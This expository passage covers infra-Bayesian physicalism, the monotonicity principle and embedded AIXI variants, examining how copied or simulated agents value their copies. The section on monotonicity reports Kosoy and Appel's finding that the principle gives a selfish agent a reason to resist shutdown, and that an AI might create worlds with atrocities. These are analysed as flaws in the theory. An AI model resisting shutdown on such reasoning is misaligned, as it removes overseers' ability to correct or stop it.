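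The theory requires logical rather than physical continuity. Kosoy told Filan that general anaesthesia would not break it, because the sequence of observations and actions resumes where it stopped. The definition also covers only the *earlier* parts of a history, so a predictor that gives a simulated agent one false observation after a true past hasn't created a false memory in this sense, and the agent remains responsible for its response.

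A deceived instance can also have a real history. In Yudkowsky's experiment, some copy wakes in a green room whichever way the coin lands. If a technician creates 100 instances with exactly that copy's memories, their history is real because the copy has lived through it. The fair counterfactual then gives them the same action as the copy, as the naive one does. If the agent cares about these deceived instances, the fair counterfactual therefore doesn't protect it against fines on them. It helps only with false memories that no instance, simulated or not, has acquired step by step.

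Kosoy and Appel introduced the fair counterfactual so that agents could learn. An agent that takes responsibility for every false memory can't rely on what it remembers, so it can't learn anything with certainty. This is a reason to want the rule, not a fact about physics. The theory treats whatever the deceived instance does as an external event.

The definition is also tentative. Kosoy and Appel have one result in its favour, that the condition a policy imposes depends only on what the policy does in histories it could itself produce. They have not proved that the agents learn. Kosoy only sketched for Filan a guarantee that an agent able to run an experiment without loss does as well as if it had known the result from the start. Every theorem in the quantum application holds with either counterfactual, so those theorems don't favour one over the other.

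### Recovering the Cartesian case

A physicalist theory should give the same answer as a Cartesian one when a problem has only one agent, one stream of actions and one stream of observations, and Kosoy and Appel prove that infra-Bayesian physicalism does.

The translation of the Cartesian problem into infra-Bayesian physicalism treats the agent's own responses to histories as the only programs, so a computational universe is a policy. The physical states are complete sequences of actions and observations. The hypothesis has total Knightian uncertainty about the policy, and for each policy the Cartesian environment determines the probabilities of the sequences.

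For example, suppose a coin decides whether the agent sees a red or a green room, and the agent then raises its left or right hand. If it sees red and raises its left hand, the largest possible $\alpha$ contains the two of the four policies that raise the left hand on red. These policies give the same action on red, so the program is realised on "red", but they give different actions on green, so it may be unrealised on "green". The bridge transform thus gives the Cartesian picture, in which only one history happens. Smaller sets $\alpha$ are also allowed, but under the monotonicity principle they are never worse for the agent, so they don't affect the worst case.

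With the fair counterfactual, every policy then has the same worst-case expected loss as in the Cartesian theory. The proof requires that the environment respond only to what the agent has done, so it does not cover Newcomb's problem or counterfactual mugging, where the simulation may be a second instance of the agent. Another theorem extends this result to an agent with a computer that can run other programs, provided that their outputs are unrelated to the agent's own. Agreement with the Cartesian theory ends when the agent simulates itself, because it should then expect to experience the simulations.

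Even where the two theories evaluate policies alike, they start with different priors. One can describe a selfish physicalist agent as a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior. AIXI's prior gives some weight to every computable prior, but this doesn't let AIXI learn physicalism from experience, because a description of the unusual prior includes the agent's source code and AIXI, being uncomputable, has none. A computable agent that is highly intelligent by AIXI's standard must have long source code, so it gives physicalism a very small prior weight and needs a great deal of data to adopt it. Translating a Cartesian problem into physicalist terms also requires the source code, so an intelligent physicalist would likewise be slow to accept that it existed outside the physical world.

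### Is it an objective fact that a program runs?

A physicalist theory is supposed to privilege no observer, but the bridge transform takes as its input a hypothesis, which is some agent's belief. Kosoy and Appel prove that if a computational universe belongs to $\alpha$ in some physical state, the hypothesis must allow that universe together with that state. Any mathematical fact that is certain under the hypothesis therefore counts as realised everywhere, so for an agent that is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, even an empty world realises the sum.

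Knowing what a program would output could affect which copies a hypothesis implies exist. Suppose Alice has proved that a certain agent would raise its left hand on seeing a red room, while Bob has no idea what it would do. Although they agree that there are no red rooms, Alice's hypothesis implies that the world realises the agent's program on "red", whereas Bob's leaves this open.

Kosoy and Appel suggest that the disagreement may be less deep than it looks, because anyone who learns a fact is part of the physical world. Alice's proof exists in her brain or on paper, and it would have been different if the program's output had been different. If Bob knows that Alice reasons correctly and will find the proof, he should agree that the program is realised, with the instance in Alice's notes and not in a red room.

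The reply works best for facts that somebody has worked out, and it assumes that the observers know about each other. It doesn't help if Alice is certain of something false, since Bob has no reason to accept a computation that gives the wrong output. It also doesn't show that two agents who describe physics at different levels of detail will find the same instances. Kosoy and Appel would like to prove agreement theorems for physicalist agents but leave the question open.

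## What does infra-Bayesian physicalism tell a copied or simulated agent to do?

When the bridge transform shows that the world realises several of a copied agent's histories, the agent has to reduce them to a single number before it can compare policies. Kosoy and Appel's rule for a selfish agent counts only the instance that does best.

### The loss of a selfish agent

A selfish physicalist cares about which inputs its own program receives. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an agent that wants the universe to run its source code on an input describing a nice bath and some tasty food. The formal version starts from a Cartesian loss function $L$, which assigns a loss to every complete life $d$, meaning a sequence of actions and observations that continues up to some fixed last step.

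A history $h$ followed by a response $a$ is *experienced* if $h$ is real and every list in $\alpha$ shows the agent's program answering $h$ with $a$. Writing $X$ for the set of experienced histories, the physicalised loss is

$$L_{\text{phys}}(y,\alpha) = \min_{ha\,\in\,X}\;\;\max_{d \text{ begins with } ha} L(d).$$

Because of the maximum, an instance whose experience stops early, at $ha$, is assigned the loss of the worst complete life that begins with $ha$. The minimum then selects the instance with the smallest loss. Death therefore counts as the worst continuation of any history, and only the best-off copy determines the loss.

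Suppose a life lasts four steps and the loss is 1 minus the average reward. One instance gets 0.5 at every step, so its loss is 0.5. Another gets 1 for three steps before somebody deletes it. The worst completion gives it 0 for the fourth step, so its loss is 0.25. A third gets 0 at every step, so its loss is 1. The agent's loss is the lowest of the three, 0.25, and it would still be 0.25 if there were fifty more instances like the third.

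Under this rule, the agent averages over chance events but takes the minimum loss over copies. Suppose each of ten copies tosses its own fair coin and wins a prize on heads. At least one copy wins with probability 1023/1024, so the agent values this gamble almost as much as a certain prize, even though each copy has only an even chance of winning. The agent would therefore give up a lot to be copied before gambling.

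### Copies with the same history

Copies with identical histories count once, because $\alpha$ records which computations the world realises, not how often. Bostrom defends the opposite view about conscious experience. His thesis, Duplication, is that two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences. Its negation, Unification, implies that they share one.

Bostrom's first argument is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so pain would be no reason to object to it. Torturing somebody would also add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. He finds this implausible. A physicalist agent's loss function has the same consequence, because a second run of the same computation leaves $\alpha$ unchanged.

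Kosoy's objection to counting copies was that nobody can say where one computer ends and two begin, for example when a computer has thicker wires. Bostrom proposes an answer. He imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind and splits each of its wires lengthwise in stages:

1. Draw an imaginary plane along the middle of the wire, across which no current happens to flow.
2. Insert a thin sheet of insulation in that plane.
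3. Move the two halves far apart.

Drawing the plane changes nothing, and by the last stage the halves already work independently. Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in. Before that, a blockage in one half would have sent current into the other, so the halves could not have performed different computations. On this criterion, a thick wire supports only one experience until it is split. Doubling each logic gate separately doesn't double the experience, because the paired signals merge again after every gate.

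So the number of copies can be given a meaning, but then a sheet of insulation that blocks no actual current doubles the amount of suffering. Bostrom also accepts that unreliable or partly parallel hardware could produce a fractional number of identical experiences. The bridge transform avoids both results. It also relies on counterfactuals, but the relevant counterfactual is whether the world would look different if the program's output were different, and the insulation doesn't affect that.

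Not counting copies also has odd results. In Yudkowsky's experiment, 18 copies wake in green rooms on heads and 2 on tails, and the rest wake in red rooms. If the copies see only the colour, the world realises the agent's program on both "green" and "red" whichever way the coin lands. An agent whose loss depends only on its copies' histories therefore cannot prefer heads, even if the green rooms are much more pleasant. If each door has a number that the copies can read, there are 18 different green histories on heads and only 2 on tails, so an agent that adds up its copies' rewards now has a reason to prefer heads. It seems wrong for this preference to depend on door numbers that nobody cares about.

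The same applies to Sleeping Beauty's coupon, which pays £1 on tails. If a selfish Beauty sees the result immediately and then forgets it, her two awakenings on tails are the same history, so she will pay at most £1/2 for the coupon. If she collects all her winnings after the experiment, one later history contains both payments, so she will pay up to £2/3. These figures follow from the definitions if the loss falls in proportion to the money in a history.

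### When every history occurs

Bostrom also argues from cosmology. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks the data suggest, every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere. Under Unification, our actions could not then affect which experiences exist, and observations would give us little evidence. For example, if the cosmic background radiation is at 2.7 kelvin, almost all observers who measure it read 2.7, but a few deceived ones read 3.1. Under Duplication, the experience of reading 2.7 is far more common, but under Unification the two are about equally common because each exact experience exists only once.

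Kosoy and Appel deal with such hypotheses differently. If every history occurs whatever the agent does, its policy hardly affects the loss, so the hypothesis hardly affects its choice. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.9 to a world where everything happens and its best-off copy always has a loss of 0. It gives the other 0.1 to an ordinary world where going left has a loss of 0.2 and going right has a loss of 0.6. The weighted loss is 0.02 for left and 0.06 for right, so the agent goes left, as it would if it were certain of the ordinary world.

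This also removes the difficulty with Orseau's universal environment, whose weight could keep growing because some instance always has the right history. A physicalist agent behaves the same however much weight it gives that environment. Kosoy and Appel note an exception for loss functions that depend only on the agent's actions and not on its observations, but they consider such functions contrived.

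However, the agent acts sensibly only because it gives some weight to worlds where its choices matter. If it became certain that it lived in Bostrom's infinite universe, it would have almost no reason to prefer one policy to another. Until then, it acts as if the universe were small, even when most of its evidence suggests otherwise.

### Copies that part ways

In Orseau's copy-then-delete experiment, an agent that declines earns $R'$. If it accepts, its copy earns $R$ and will face the same choice, while the original earns 0 and soon disappears. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this experiment, but one can infer an answer from their definitions.

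Assume the agent knows the set-up, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's loss falls as its discounted reward rises. If it always accepts, the line of copies that keeps moving to new slots collects $R + \gamma R + \cdots = R/(1-\gamma)$. Any instance left behind gets the same rewards up to some step, then a 0, and then the worst possible continuation. The moving line therefore has the highest discounted reward and determines the loss. Always declining yields $R'/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent accepts whenever $R$ exceeds $R'$.

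Given a suitable history, AIXI makes the same choice, but only because it never expects deletion. The physicalist agent knows that one of its successors will disappear and disregards that successor. It doesn't require the elevenfold reward that Orseau's copy-centred agent did. Its choice also stays the same if we subtract 2 from every reward, because the value of the worst continuation of a deleted instance's history shifts along with all the other values.

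The same reasoning applies to Orseau's questions about the red and blue rooms. The agent accepts the deal, because a copy wakes in the blue room and receives $100,000. It accepts again on the night when the left and right copies swap rooms, and the 1,000 earlier mornings don't affect its choice. It would also accept if the copy in the red room suffered for years instead of dying painlessly.

The rule gives little guidance to a copy that is worse off than another. Suppose the copy at the street door will have a loss of 0.1, and the copy at the courtyard door will have a loss of 0.3 or 0.9, depending on its action. The minimum loss across the two copies is 0.1 either way, so the theory does not determine which action the courtyard copy should take. In practice, the agent would usually give some weight to a hypothesis with only a courtyard copy. Even with a weight of 0.01, choosing the better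 action reduces the expected loss by 0.006, which is enough to break the tie.

The courtyard copy would also choose the worse action if doing so reduced the street copy's loss by 0.01, because the agent would gain $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, which is more than the 0.006 it would give up. The courtyard copy would therefore accept a much worse life to make the street copy's slightly better.

### When the simulation has the better life

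In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, the simulated instance of the agent and the real one have the same history when they choose. They are the same computation, so the agent doesn't need to decide whether the simulation cares about the real player's money. The agent one-boxes because that produces a history ending with a million dollars, while two-boxing produces a history ending with a thousand.

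In the transparent-box problem, the simulated and real instances of the agent can see different things. The first box holds $1, and a perfect predictor puts $100 in the second only if the agent would take just that box if it saw the money there. Suppose the predictor checks this by simulating the agent in front of a full second box. If the agent would take both boxes, its simulated instance sees a full second box and its real instance sees an empty one.

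If the simulation stops as soon as the agent chooses, the simulated history gets its worst completion and the real instance determines the loss. Taking both boxes is worth $1 and taking only the full box is worth $100, so the agent earns $100. Cartesian infra-Bayesianism could guarantee only $1 here, because Murphy could make a false prediction that the agent had no chance to refute. The fair counterfactual rules this out by requiring the program to follow the policy when it sees a full box, even if the real box is empty.

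Now suppose the predictor keeps the simulation running until the agent has counted its money and responded. If the agent takes both boxes, its simulated instance gets $101, which is more than the $100 it can get by leaving the first box. If the agent's loss depends only on this money, it takes both, and the real instance gets $1.

Kosoy and Appel warn that infra-Bayesian physicalism can disagree with the Cartesian theory in this way. If a predictor simulates a selfish agent in a counterfactual situation, the agent can incur the loss of that situation, because a simulation counts as much as anything else. They suggest two remedies for future work.

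One remedy is to show that the simulations don't matter if the predictor discontinues them, since discontinued copies are not the best off. This works in the example above, but it depends on how the predictor treats its simulations. The other is a non-selfish loss function that counts only the copies in "baseline reality", but it is harder to see how to write one. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, a physicalist agent cares about which computations are running, not what they run on, so it has no preference between a thing and a simulation of it. The function would have to recognise baseline reality from the computations alone, and a sufficiently detailed simulation could include the same ones.

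The best-off rule also makes the agent immune to some threats. If a technician creates 100 deceived instances and fines them for refusing a deal, a selfish physicalist doesn't mind, as long as another copy is better off. But the agent is very easy to bribe. A promise to run one instance with a wonderful life if the agent cooperates can outweigh anything the agent could obtain for its other instances.

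### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy and Appel call their definition of the selfish loss "somewhat arbitrary". It takes the minimum loss across the agent's histories, so only the best history counts. A selfish agent could instead add up benefits across its histories, though Kosoy considers the minimum less extreme. Any definition must satisfy the monotonicity principle, which says that the loss must not increase when the world realises more computations.

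Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Let $L_{\varnothing}$ be its loss if the world realises neither experience, $L_R$ and $L_G$ its losses if the world realises only one, and $L_{RG}$ its loss if the world realises both. The principle requires

$$L_{\varnothing} \ge L_R \ge L_{RG} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\varnothing} \ge L_G \ge L_{RG}.$$

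Having neither experience must be the worst case and having both the best. It doesn't matter what happens in the rooms.

The principle follows from the bridge transform, which can never rule out that a further program is running. Kosoy and Appel make this connection exact by proving that any loss function can be replaced with a monotonic one without changing any worst-case expected loss. The replacement gives each situation the highest loss found in that situation or in any situation where further programs are also running.

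Suppose the agent sees something terrible in the red room and something pleasant in the green one, and would prefer never to see the red room.

| What the world realises | Loss the agent would like to assign | Loss that takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither experience | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Only the red room | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the green room | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent now treats an empty world as just as bad as a world with only the red room. If the green room exists, the agent has no reason to prevent the red one.

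Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, dying is never better for a selfish agent than living, however bad its life, and creating another copy of it never makes things worse, even if that copy suffers. Kosoy and Appel point out that this gives such an agent a reason to resist shutdown. Similarly, for an agent with unselfish goals, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything that matters, and adding a separate world full of misery does no harm.

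Most people would disagree with these judgements. Kosoy described the monotonicity principle to Filan as "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". Filan gave the example of two programs, one that is a happy person and one that is an unfortunate person who wishes not to exist. A monotonic agent can't want the first to run and the second not to. About a year after the theory appeared, Kosoy still considered this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it.

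### Four responses

Kosoy and Appel list four ways to respond. They find it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but that humans aren't perfect physicalists. Humans could evolve without being perfect physicalists, and took centuries to stop treating their own minds as metaphysically special. To describe human preferences, we might then need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physical universe, perhaps with a "theory of epiphenomena" that predicts which copy "I" will be. This would explain the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the physicalist is right about suffering copies. It would also bring back the question of which copy to expect to be, which physicalism was supposed to make unnecessary.

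The formalism may also be wrong. Kosoy and Appel mention an easy repair, keeping only the largest sets $\alpha$ that the bridge transform allows. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn, because new knowledge of mathematics or physics could then add possibilities instead of removing them.

A subtler response is that an agent has never died before, so unless its beliefs are dogmatic, it can't be sure what follows death and gives some probability to outcomes better than the worst one. Somebody who prefers death to torture may therefore have monotonic values and a prior that doesn't favour complete extinction. This could explain the preference for death, but it explains less convincingly why people object to creating a suffering copy, since nobody has to die for that copy not to exist.

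The last option is to accept the principle and its odd consequences. Kosoy and Appel argue that the practical harm might be small even if an AI applied the principle to a human user's goals. The AI would choose wrongly if its only options were the destruction of everything and something worse, but by then a great deal would already have gone wrong. It could also err by creating several separate worlds, some good and some terrible. They think it would usually have no incentive to do so, but that an AI serving both Alice and Bob might build a world for each, even though Alice's world would contain things that Bob considers atrocities. They add that they may have overlooked other failures.

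### A version without the principle

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) develops the repair that Kosoy and Appel had called easy. Ogren credits Kosoy with all of the paper's mathematics.

Ogren redefines a hypothesis as a set $\Theta$ of contributions on pairs $(y, \alpha)$, leaving out physical states. He calls $\Theta$ a *computationalist hypothesis* if its members meet the two conditions of the bridge transform, except that what remains after replacing $y$ by $s(y)$ keeps its $\alpha$ and must belong to $\Theta$ itself.

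Suppose there are three computational universes, 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis allows the pair $(1, \{1,2,3\})$, it must also allow $(2, \{1,2,3\})$ and $(3, \{1,2,3\})$. So an agent can't be certain of the result of a computation that nothing in the world depends on. In the original theory, the hypothesis would also have to allow pairs with smaller sets, such as $(1, \{1\})$, in which the world realises more computations. Ogren drops this requirement, which also removes the monotonicity principle.

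To get such a hypothesis from a belief about programs and physics, he uses the conservative bridge transform:

1. Apply the original bridge transform, which Ogren calls "liberal".
2. Keep only the maximal contributions, in which no weight can move to a larger $\alpha$ and no weight can be added.
3. For every function $s$, add what remains of these contributions after the same replacement.
4. Add all mixtures and limits of these contributions, and everything obtained by lowering their weights.

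For the unplugged computer, this leaves only the set with both outputs, so the program certainly isn't running. For the lamp that depends on a program half the time, the probability that the program is unrealised is now exactly 0.5, rather than at most 0.5, for contributions whose weights add up to 1.

Ogren proves that this procedure always gives a computationalist hypothesis, that it can produce every such hypothesis, and that applying it again changes nothing. Mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist. He treats these results as weak evidence that the concept is natural.

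Another of his results is that if one program runs only when a second program gives a certain output, the second program must be at least partly realised. Suppose a machine will create a copy of the agent only if the agent would accept some offer. The agent's response to the offer is then also a realised computation, so nobody can make a copy's existence depend on the agent's choice without also creating an instance that makes the choice.

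The new version has the drawback Kosoy and Appel expected, that learning more can bring back excluded possibilities. But it lets a selfish agent with several copies have many kinds of loss function. Ogren says that monotonicity had limited the original theory to agents that care only about their best-off copy. This slightly overstates the restriction, since adding up the copies' non-negative rewards is also monotonic. Agents that care about the average or the worst-off copy need the new version, because adding a badly-off copy makes the average or the worst case worse.

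Orseau's copy-then-delete experiment shows how much now depends on this choice. The table assumes that $\gamma = 0.9$, that $R'$ is positive, and that a deleted copy's future rewards count as 0.

| What the selfish agent counts | When it accepts | Monotonic? |
|---|---|---|
| Its best-off copy | $R > R'$ | Yes |
| The sum of all its copies' rewards | $R > R'$ | Yes, if no reward is negative |
| All copies, dividing the weight equally at each copying | $R > 11R'$ | No |
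| Its worst-off copy | Never | No |

The third row is Orseau's copy-centred agent again, with its elevenfold premium. Without the monotonicity principle, physicalism is compatible with almost any attitude to being copied, so the answer again depends on the values the theorist chooses. The new theory still doesn't count copies with identical histories. Its loss functions also depend only on $y$ and $\alpha$, so Bostrom's second brain in pain still adds nothing to the loss.

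A non-monotonic agent can at least avoid creating suffering instances of other minds. Ogren discusses the worry that an agent might cause suffering by simulating a person in detail to predict their reaction. This gives the agent a reason to use rough predictions, which needn't realise the full computation. One can know that a person would dislike something without working out exactly how their brain would respond. Ogren notes that this caution could interfere with learning, and suggests exempting simulations on a single trusted computer.

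Neither version has a theory of learning yet, which Ogren calls the biggest remaining gap. He also proposes looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies. Such a list might settle whether the liberal or the conservative transform is correct, and therefore whether an agent should allow for copies it has no evidence of.

Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle in the new version still reflects a limit on learning, because an agent can't confidently learn that a program isn't running. A non-monotonic agent might therefore pay someone every year not to run a suffering copy of it, without ever being able to confirm that the payments work.

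## Do other theories that place the agent inside its world handle copies?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism still has no theory of learning, whereas AIXI's mixture of programs has theorems about how quickly its predictions improve. Several researchers have therefore tried to put the agent inside its world while keeping AIXI's tools. Some of the resulting agents can meet a copy of themselves and treat their own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. The test is harder when such an agent is one of several instances and doesn't know which one it is.

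### An agent on the world's tape

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), one of the earliest proposals and the most drastic, models the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine does all the agent's computing and treats the agent's tape like any other working memory, so it can rewrite or erase the agent's program and memories.

Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's tape at step $t$. The value of the contents so far is

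$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into $\pi_t$, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the discount weight. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length. The formula contains no actions or observations, because the world and the agent write on the same tape.

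Orseau and Ring give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Stray patterns can drift in and destroy the heart, so a good initial square has to avoid them.

Suppose that the square can build a second heart elsewhere, and that each heart has an independent 50% chance of surviving. If the utility function $u$ depends only on the original cells, the second heart adds nothing. If utility is 1 while any heart survives, the second heart raises expected utility from 0.5 to 0.75. If utility is proportional to the number of surviving hearts, the second heart doubles expected utility. A copied agent's attitude to its copies therefore depends on $u$, which the theorist chooses. Orseau and Ring include "Who is the agent?" among the questions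 their framework makes it possible to discuss, but they don't answer it.

Predictors cause fewer problems, because $\rho$ depends on the whole initial program, whereas an environment in AIXI's class receives only the agent's actions. If a predictor reads the tape before filling Newcomb's opaque box, $\rho$ gives a full box high probability for programs that one-box and low probability for the others. This also works with transparent boxes. The best program also needs no belief about which instance it is, because its value already includes the effects of every instance the world runs.

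All this is easy because the theory leaves the choice to the process that defines the initial program, such as its programmers. Orseau and Ring write that only this process exercises genuine choice. Their equation ranks programs for a designer who already has $\rho$, and doesn't specify what a running program should compute. They admit we "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$, and no program does well under every $\rho$, since for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. This supports Wyeth and Hutter's complaint that the model assumes too little.

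### Why AIXI cannot expect to meet itself

Other theories keep the actions and observations but enlarge the set of hypotheses. A Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the truth if its prior gives the true hypothesis positive weight, a condition called a *grain of truth*. AIXI doesn't meet this condition if its environment contains another AIXI, because none of its hypotheses can carry out AIXI's calculation.

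Adding the missing agent to the hypotheses doesn't help, as Alexander Meulemans and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Suppose two players each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and player 1's best policy is missing from player 2's list. Adding it changes player 2's predictions, which may give player 2 a new best policy that is missing from player 1's list. Adding that one may change player 1's best policy, and so on. The players need lists that already contain the best policies of agents who use those same lists.

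Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to construct such lists in 2015. They used a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program can ask it whether some program, which may also consult the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly $p$.

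The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong. If the oracle answers yes with probability $t$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-t$. The only consistent value is $t = 1/2$, because the program's probability of outputting 1 then equals the threshold, where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

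A program can estimate a probability to any precision by repeating the same question with different values of $p$. An agent with access to the oracle can therefore calculate expected rewards and choose the best action, which makes the agent one of the programs in its own list. If a program may run forever without printing anything, the oracle can arbitrarily assign the missing probability to 0 or 1.

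Wyeth and Hutter consider this "reflective AIXI" an excellent approach to embeddedness, partly because a program can approximate some reflective oracles by revising its answers indefinitely. They see the agent's unlimited computing power as the main limitation. Reflective AIXI can predict another reflective AIXI, but it treats that agent as part of an environment separate from itself.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also has beliefs about its own behaviour. It has one mixture of programs for the environment and another for its own policy. At each step it picks the best action, assuming that it will later act as the policy mixture predicts. The policy mixture then learns to predict these improved actions, and under further assumptions Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI. One of these assumptions is a grain of truth about its own policy, which Catt and colleagues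 didn't establish but which reflective oracles can provide. However, Self-AIXI's actions never change its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing about a copy from deciding to cooperate.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI uses the Solomonoff prior to predict the whole history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ as a single string, actions included. To choose an action, it calculates the probabilities of the next percept given the history and each possible action, then plans ahead with them as AIXI does. Conditioning on an action shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave it a higher probability. If one hypothesis implies that two identical machines will both cooperate and another implies that both will defect, conditioning on "I cooperate" shifts weight toward the first. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

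The drawback is that a hypothesis now gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, even if it predicts the percepts badly. Suppose each action is 0 or 1, and the environment repeats it as the percept. One hypothesis predicts every percept with certainty but gives each action a probability of 0.5, so it gives each step a probability of 0.5. A second hypothesis gives the action taken a probability of 0.9 but the correct percept only 0.6, so it gives each step a probability of 0.54. After 50 steps, the second hypothesis's weight has grown by a factor of about 47 relative to the first.

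If the rival is computable, a third hypothesis predicts the actions as well as the rival does and the percepts perfectly, and it soon outweighs both. But Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's distribution never reliably gives high probability to the next percept repeating the action, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts tends to 0. This can't happen with ordinary AIXI. If its prior weight for the repeating environment is 1/1000, it gives the whole sequence of observed percepts a probability of at least 1/1000, whatever the actions.

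No program can generate the misleading actions, so Wyeth and Hutter imagine that an adversary chooses them. They assume this because joint AIXI's own actions are also outside its hypotheses, and it is hard to guarantee anything about such a sequence.

*Normalising* the distribution removes the failure. The probabilities it gives to the next symbol can add up to less than 1, and normalising divides them by their sum, so 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The normalised distribution learns to predict any deterministic environment, even with adversarial actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. Normalising also has a drawback for an agent that may be copied and deleted. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpreted the missing probability as AIXI's estimate that it is about to die, and on that interpretation a normalised agent never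 expects to die.

Nobody knows what joint AIXI would do if it chose its own actions. It may never produce the misleading sequences, so the failure may never occur in practice, but no one has proved that it learns to act well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter add that its decision rule is arguably short-sighted, because it treats its present action as evidence but not its planned later actions.

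They also define another mixture, which may combine the advantages of both approaches. The action can count as evidence within each hypothesis, but the hypotheses' weights depend only on how well they have predicted the percepts. This mixture learns the repeating environment for the same reason AIXI does.

### Playing against a proven copy

In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the environment always repeats the agent's action, because the copy does whatever the agent does. Meulemans and colleagues use a version in which the agent has conclusive proof that its opponent runs the same program. The agent's payoffs are:

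| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A *decoupled* agent, whose beliefs about its own policy and about the environment are independent, assigns probability $q$ to its copy cooperating. Cooperating is then worth $2q$ and defecting is worth $3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$, so defecting is always better by 1. Both players defect, and each gets 1. The proof doesn't help because the agent uses the same $q$ for both actions.

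The agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have beliefs about *universes* instead. A universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. If the agent supposes that it takes action $a$ after history $h$, the weight of each universe becomes

$$w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)},$$

where $\rho$ is the weighted average of all the universes. Given the proof, only universes in which the players act alike remain. If the agent supposes that it cooperates, it is left with those in which the copy cooperates too, so cooperating is worth 2. Defecting is worth 1 by the same reasoning, so the agent cooperates. No universe contains a causal link between the two simultaneous moves. They are connected only because the agent doesn't yet know which universe it is in.

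If the agent were certain that it would defect, $\rho(a \mid h)$ would be 0 for cooperating and the formula would be undefined, as in the problem of the five- and ten-dollar bills. The theory avoids this by requiring a *grain of uncertainty*, which means that $\rho$ gives every finite history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything is random is enough to ensure this.

### How much suspicion is enough?

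Without proof, the agent has to infer whether the other player is a copy from that player's behaviour. Suppose the agent assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other player being an exact copy, and $1-\alpha$ to the other player's policy being drawn independently from the same distribution as its own. The two play many rounds and see each other's moves, but care only about the current round.

Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy from this distribution defects $k$ times in a row against a defector. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other player is a copy is

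$$\frac{\alpha\,m_k}{\alpha\,m_k + (1-\alpha)\,m_k^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

The square appears because two independent players must both happen to defect $k$ times. The agent's cooperation makes the other player's cooperation more likely by exactly this probability. With the payoffs above, cooperating is better once this probability exceeds 1/2.

If $\alpha$ is 10% and $m_k$ halves in each of the first four rounds, the probability changes like this:

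| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability of a copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |

The agent cooperates from the fifth round on. If the other player is a copy with the same beliefs, it also cooperates from then on. But if policies that always defect against a defector make up 20% of the prior, $m_k$ never falls below 0.2 and the probability that the other player is a copy never exceeds 36%. Two identical agents then defect forever, although each predicts the other correctly.

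The prior therefore matters a great deal. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours a large $\alpha$, because a universe with two identical agents needs only one agent program. But this advantage applies to individual pairs of agents, and there are many more ways for two agents to differ than to be identical. The argument therefore doesn't show that $\alpha$ is above 1/2, which it must be for the agent to cooperate in the first round.

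They measure the *functional similarity* between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ by

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

where $w(\pi,\nu)$ is the prior weight of the universe that combines the two. Suppose a policy has a prior weight of 1/1000 and $\alpha$ is 10%. The universe in which both players follow that policy has about 101 times the weight it would have if the players were independent, so $S$ is about 6.7 bits. If the prior treats policy and environment as independent, $S$ is always 0, and the embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. Its cooperation with copies thus depends entirely on the correlations in its prior.

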